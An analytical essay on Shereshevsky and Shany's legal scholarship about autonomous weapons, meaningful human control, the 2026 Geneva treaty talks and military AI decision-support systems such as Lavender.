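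The other difficulty is that, because of secrecy, experts writing about targeting software may not know what it does, how often it fails or whether an army has used it. A manual on direct participation in hostilities, by contrast, can draw on decades of visible wars. Secrecy also hampers arguments about customary international law, because when an army conceals a weapon, other governments see little practice that they could accept or protest against.

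### Evolution or revolution

Before anyone writes new rules for a military technology, they have to decide whether the existing ones are inadequate. Shereshevsky treats this as a choice between evolution, in which lawyers adapt the existing rules, and revolution, in which the technology is so different that it needs new ones.

The scholars he cites differ on how well existing law fits new military technology. Schmitt wrote that drones raise very few legal issues of their own, since a missile fired from one is subject to the same law as a missile fired from a piloted aircraft. Kristen Eichensehr proposed a general presumption that most of the law of war applies to most new technologies most of the time. Rebecca Crootof accepted this presumption but argued that some features of autonomous weapons require lawyers to revise rules or create new ones. The older rules were written on the assumption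 that a person decides whether to attack, but autonomous weapons do not need a person to make that decision.

Shereshevsky chose to let existing law evolve to cover enhanced soldiers, at least while the changes to the human body remain modest. But his treatment of the laser protocol shows that this approach can involve considerable law-making, because two careful readings of the same existing rule gave opposite answers about whether an army may blind someone. A government that says current law is sufficient still has to specify which reading it means.

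In a footnote to *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky later summarised the 2022 article as holding that existing norms are the best way to address new technology because law-making is politically unavailable. The abstract of *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies* supports only part of this summary. Shereshevsky wrote there that new treaties were very unlikely, but also that states and non-state actors were increasingly making law informally, so law-making in his wide sense was available, if difficult. In the abstract he describes what those actors do, without judging what the law should be or saying that existing norms are the best answer.

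### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The negotiations on autonomous weapon systems (AWS) are a good test of his forecast. He published it six months after states failed to agree to negotiate a treaty at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The next review conference met in Geneva in November 2026.

Supporters of a treaty had prepared for the conference. In June, the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to use it to start negotiations on a new protocol, and in August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to a *Guardian* report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico,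 New Zealand and Panama) led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

However, the convention has 128 parties and works by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account openly sympathetic to the treaty's supporters, described how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. During the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone an hour and a half later.

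The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The states have not settled what it will contain or whether it will be binding, and turning it into a protocol would take another consensus decision. Ziegler (2026) likewise reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties had failed to agree on a specific mandate for a binding ban.

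So the forecast has held for four years. The events also partly fit his explanation. Løvold names Russia and the United States, two leading military powers, as the states that weakened the text, and none of the seven countries leading the push has comparable military power. But under a consensus rule a single government can stop a treaty for any reason, so the result is weak evidence of how many states with advanced weapons would have accepted one.

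Supporters could still negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as willing states did for mines and cluster munitions. Charli Carpenter had already recommended another route for autonomous weapons in an article that Shereshevsky cites. Such a treaty would prove him wrong about whether states can make new law on the subject. But if the leading military powers stayed out, his point about unequal technology would largely stand, and those powers' lawyers would still be arguing about what the existing rules require.

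## The argument for human control of autonomous weapons

No treaty governs autonomous weapons, so lawyers have to work out from existing law whether an army may use one. Most critics argue that machines will break that law. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky argue that there is a strong reason to object even to a machine that never breaks it. They assume that an autonomous weapon could follow the rules on targeting at least as well as soldiers do, and they leave aside who would answer for its mistakes. International Law Reporter announced a draft in April 2025 (*Shereshevsky & Shany*) with Shereshevsky's name first, but the published article lists Shany first.

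Their subject is meaningful human control, a phrase that caught on in the UN talks. Shany told an interviewer in Software Engineering Daily's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that he thinks it caught on because it means different things to different people. Some governments consider it enough that engineers tested the weapon properly beforehand. He and Shereshevsky use the phrase more narrowly, to mean a human's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during an engagement, either by approving the attack or by watching with the power to stop it. They don't count designing the weapon or sending it into an area as meaningful human control.

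### Permission to hold fire

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires them to.
2. The freedom to hold fire is part of human dignity, both for the person who might shoot and for the person who might be shot.
3. An AWS without human control removes that freedom from the attack.
4. There is therefore a strong reason not to use such weapons, even if they obey IHL better than people do.

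Hardly anyone disputes the claim about IHL. The law lets an army that finds an enemy platoon asleep bomb it or leave it alone. Among the reasons Shany gives in the interview for sparing lawful targets, a soldier may feel sorry for the enemy or doubt that he is a threat, and a government may want to avoid escalation or fear retaliation against its own leaders. This restraint saves many lives, but the law doesn't require it. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that AWS would always use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

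They support the premise about dignity with a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, as retold by the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell saw a man jump out of the enemy trench and run along the parapet, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't shoot, and he says the trousers were part of the reason, though he admits that he was a poor shot and that the man was a hundred yards away. He had come to shoot "Fascists", and a man holding up his trousers was visibly "a fellow-creature". Walzer tells the story alongside several others in which soldiers spared an enemy they could lawfully have killed. He thinks these refusals to kill are central to what it means to say that someone has a right to life.

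Shany and Shereshevsky take the story to be about choice, though many readers would take it to be about compassion. In their view, Orwell's ability to step outside his role as a soldier matters more than whether he did so from pity, principle or whim. Because a soldier has that freedom, the outcome isn't yet settled for the person in the sights. They draw on Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is partly the author of their own life, and add that dignity includes the belief that nobody's story is already written. Alex Leveringhaus had earlier objected that killer robots cannot do otherwise. Shany and Shereshevsky's main addition is to connect that moral point to the structure of IHL.

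Orwell's story partly suits their argument, because his motives were mixed and he still had the choice. But the story is moving because he saw a person where he had expected a Fascist. Few philosophers would quote it if he had decided by tossing a coin. It also gives weak support to the claim about the target's hope. The running man probably never knew that Orwell had him in his sights, so he gained his life rather than hope. Someone under a drone often can't tell whether a person is controlling it either.

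Shany and Shereshevsky in effect make two arguments. One is about dignity and applies even to a single attack. The other is about the total amount of killing, which depends on how often people actually hold fire. Some of the objections below weaken only one of these arguments.

### Programmers, cruelty and machines that show mercy

Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules people gave it and decides nothing itself, so when it kills, a human has decided to kill. That human has chosen a general class of targets rather than a specific target, but militaries have done this for decades. A helicopter crew can fire a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, at a sonar contact, and the torpedo will seek out any submarine within range. Soldiers who lay down barrage fire aim at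 an area rather than at particular people.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that it isn't clear what morally separates a soldier's decision from a programmer's. They answer that the programmer and the commander choose in advance, after which nobody can have a last-minute change of heart. This distinguishes an AWS from a rifle, but not obviously from the torpedo, which they don't discuss. They could accept that the torpedo raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Their argument about the total amount of killing gives them a better answer, since a torpedo fired at one sonar contact can't attack every lawful target in a region.

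Heller also argues that soldiers who are free to show mercy are also free to be cruel. He says compassion can't prevent accidents, citing an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. He adds that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it, although the Vietnam figure he relies on is for soldiers who shot at the enemy. Mercy can also put others in danger. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring day and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller points out that a spared soldier may go on to kill, and that an army defending its country could lose if enough of its soldiers held back.

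Shany and Shereshevsky accept that anger and cruelty lead soldiers to break the law, but try to avoid the objection by basing their case on choice rather than kindness. This works for their argument about dignity, because a soldier who can choose has agency even if he chooses badly. Their argument about the amount of killing, however, requires human restraint to save more people than human cruelty and error kill, and they offer no estimate. Heller's figures don't settle the matter either, since they cover the share of soldiers who shoot in a firefight, not the targets that commanders decide never to attack. Shany sounded less sure in the Software Engineering Daily interview, where he warned against romanticizing human decisions and called the question "a close call".

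Engineers might also build a machine that sometimes holds fire. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their argument, especially the part based on IHL's permissive structure. They are less sure how it would affect the argument about dignity, because any mercy would also be programmed. They saw few signs that any state planned to build such a machine, and by April 2026 Shany still hadn't heard of a military programme to do so. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Arthur Holland Michel describes a further difficulty with machines that refuse orders. If a weapon stops its user from breaking the law, the user hasn't really chosen to comply. By the same reasoning, an army whose drones spared people automatically would save lives but would not be showing restraint in the sense that Orwell did.

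Shany and Shereshevsky's largest concession is that if AWS could dramatically reduce suffering, this might outweigh everything they say about choice. They claim that their argument raises the bar for using such weapons, but they don't say how high. Heller thinks it is ethically problematic to reject a weapon that would kill fewer civilians and cause less needless suffering among soldiers. He restated this in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), which responds to three other critics and came out before the final version of *Programmed to Obey*. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to *Programmed to Obey*.

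### From dignity to law

A moral objection to a weapon doesn't make it illegal. Shany and Shereshevsky find no rule of international humanitarian law that expressly requires human control, and they think it would be hard to argue that existing law bans autonomous weapons. They would prefer states to write a specific rule. Since states haven't, the two scholars look to more general principles for a legal basis.

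One possible basis in IHL for requiring human control is the Martens clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. Under the clause, people in situations not covered by treaties remain protected by "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience". If the freedom to hold fire is part of humanity in war, a lawyer could use the clause to fill the gap with a requirement of human control. The ICRC reasoned similarly in its 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities. No explicit rule required soldiers to capture an enemy fighter instead of killing him when they could, so the ICRC derived a duty to use the least harmful means from the principles of humanity and military necessity.

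However, key states and commentators largely rejected the guidance, and a requirement that armies don't accept would probably change little. The more serious risk is that other lawyers can use general principles too. Military lawyers, for example, could appeal to necessity to justify attacking an armed group's financial assets or refusing to let relief supplies through. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that their argument is safer because it comes from IHL's own structure of permissions. But a government lawyer could answer that permission to attack is also part of that structure, so this basis reduces the risk only somewhat.

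They think human rights law is a stronger basis. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, had argued that the right to life includes a right to a dignified life, and that a person facing a machine can't appeal to the humanity of the enemy. The Human Rights Committee, the UN expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, addressed some of these concerns in its 2019 General Comment 36. The committee said that AWS "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, and that states should therefore not develop and use them unless it has been established that their use complies with that right and other international law. Heyns and Shany were both members of the committee at the time.

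The comment is a non-binding text from a body with considerable authority, much like the texts Shereshevsky had studied for years. In it, the committee asks states to show that the weapons are lawful but doesn't say that they can't be lawful. The comment also doesn't mention the freedom to hold fire. Shany and Shereshevsky argue only that this freedom fits what the committee says elsewhere about personal autonomy and dignity.

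They then have to justify applying human rights law on the battlefield. When two bodies of law apply to the same situation, lawyers first try to reconcile them. If that fails, the more specific law, or *lex specialis*, takes priority, and for the conduct of hostilities that is normally IHL. Shany and Shereshevsky respond that IHL does not address the dignity of people whom machines attack, just as it does not address privacy and data protection. Some scholars already treat human rights law as the more specific law on those subjects, and the two propose doing the same for human control.

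This is probably the article's most original legal step, and it depends on what IHL's silence means. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a weapon doesn't need specific authorization to be legal. A state that wants AWS can therefore argue that the question is already settled because IHL doesn't prohibit them. The proposal also relies on the body of law whose growing role in war worried Shereshevsky in 2016.

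Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that states may not accept the argument, that human rights law has almost never governed targeting decisions, and that General Comment 36 leaves doubt about whether the obligation exists. The right to life also isn't absolute in this context, so a state could argue that the weapon's better record justifies using it.

Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that states be required to show, in weapon reviews, that an AWS is likely to improve compliance with IHL by enough to make up for the loss of human choice. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and states outside the protocol could hold similar reviews. In practice this is closer to Heller's position than the rest of the article suggests. Heller wants people to certify a weapon before use, when they have time to think, instead of supervising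 it in combat. He also puts the burden on the state, but he asks it to show only that the machine would comply at least as well as soldiers, while Shany and Shereshevsky want it to comply clearly better. A review is a weak safeguard under either standard, though, because states conduct these reviews themselves and rarely publish them.

### Why decision-support systems are exempt

Armies already use decision-support systems on a large scale, and critics say that the people who approve the systems' recommendations have little real control. They often point to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Shany and Shereshevsky imagine a system that reports a weapons cache in a residential building and rates it as certain that no civilians are there. A commander in intense fighting may not question the report. Shany and Shereshevsky call the assumption that people defer in this way "questionable",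 but adopt it to see whether their argument would also cover decision-support systems.

Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that it wouldn't, for two reasons. First, an officer who trusts the machine is relying on it to identify lawful targets, and can still decline to attack one for some other reason, as Orwell did. Second, they care about the formal ability to choose, even under strong pressure. Soldiers act under fear, orders and peer pressure, and courts still hold them responsible for their crimes. The exemption covers only the argument about dignity. They say the legality of decision-support systems still depends mostly on their accuracy and reliability.

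They don't test this formal standard against evidence of how people use the systems, so the assessment that follows is not theirs. Some of the best evidence comes from a later experiment by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. Shereshevsky summarised it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the strike might harm many civilians. More detailed information removed the difference. The three researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

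The study is almost certainly *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They call the result algorithmic aversion, a reluctance to rely on machines. By contrast, the Australian Army Research Centre reports experiments in which AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions.

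These findings count against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But an experiment can't easily reproduce the pace of a war. A reader of Schneier on Security quoted a passage from the paper about Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly identified more than 37,000 targets early in the Gaza war. The paper cites reports that many operators approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The experiment measured trust in the source of a suggestion, while the reports are about how much time people had to judge it. An officer who prefers a human analyst to a machine in an experiment might still approve the machine's hundredth target of the day with little scrutiny.

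The war with Iran in 2026 made the question more urgent. Lorber (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, describes an American shift towards making AI a basic part of the chain of command. On the first day of the war, a US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In April, Shany stressed that outsiders did not know whether AI was involved. He mentioned to Software Engineering Daily one hypothesis that an AI system had used outdated material, which still showed the school as part of a military base ten years after the two were separated. Some reports also pointed to limited human review.

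If that is what happened, the failure was mainly one of accuracy and checking, which Shany and Shereshevsky never exempted. It doesn't refute their claim that someone could have said no, but it suggests that this ability may be worth little to the people under attack. With 20 seconds and a long queue of targets, an officer has almost no chance to notice the equivalent of a man holding up his trousers. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini would extend the requirement of human control to decision-support systems, largely because time pressure and opaque software can displace human agency while leaving formal authority in place. Their view seems better if human control is meant to give the target a real chance of mercy.

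Shany's later remarks also somewhat weaken the comparison with criminal responsibility. He told Software Engineering Daily that prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone for a war crime committed through an AI system, because they have to prove intent and operators may not understand what the system does. An officer who lacks this understanding may still have a choice, so the remarks don't contradict the comparison. But courts can't confirm officers' agency by holding them responsible if the law doesn't allow most of them to be convicted.

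### Restraint when targets are plentiful

Shereshevsky now thinks decision-support systems are more dangerous for the scale of destruction they allow than for automation bias. In the Carnegie essay, he describes another article with Shany, about what they call the principle of restraint. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't find or attack them all. He gives the example of human analysts who identify a hundred targets in a year, and an AI system that produces fifty a day. An army with that system could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. He says this argument is theoretical and lacks the kind of evidence he has on automation bias.

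He and Shany had raised the same worry about the amount of killing in connection with AWS, and it applies here even though a human approves every strike. *Programmed to Obey* already mentioned the danger in a footnote. The newer work makes it much clearer that decision-support systems are exempt from only one of the two arguments.

He and Shany explore a stricter rule of proportionality as one response. The law could presume that a strike with such a system is illegal if civilian harm passes a fixed threshold, or it could allow strikes that harm civilians only when the target is of high value. The second option would require someone to rank targets by value. He had resisted this kind of ranking for enhanced soldiers, but here it would only add a limit on strikes. He also recognises the danger that the defending side might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

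He also doesn't know whether removing the systems would help much. In a dense city, with deep hatred between the two sides, an army without the systems might attack as many targets as its human analysts could find.
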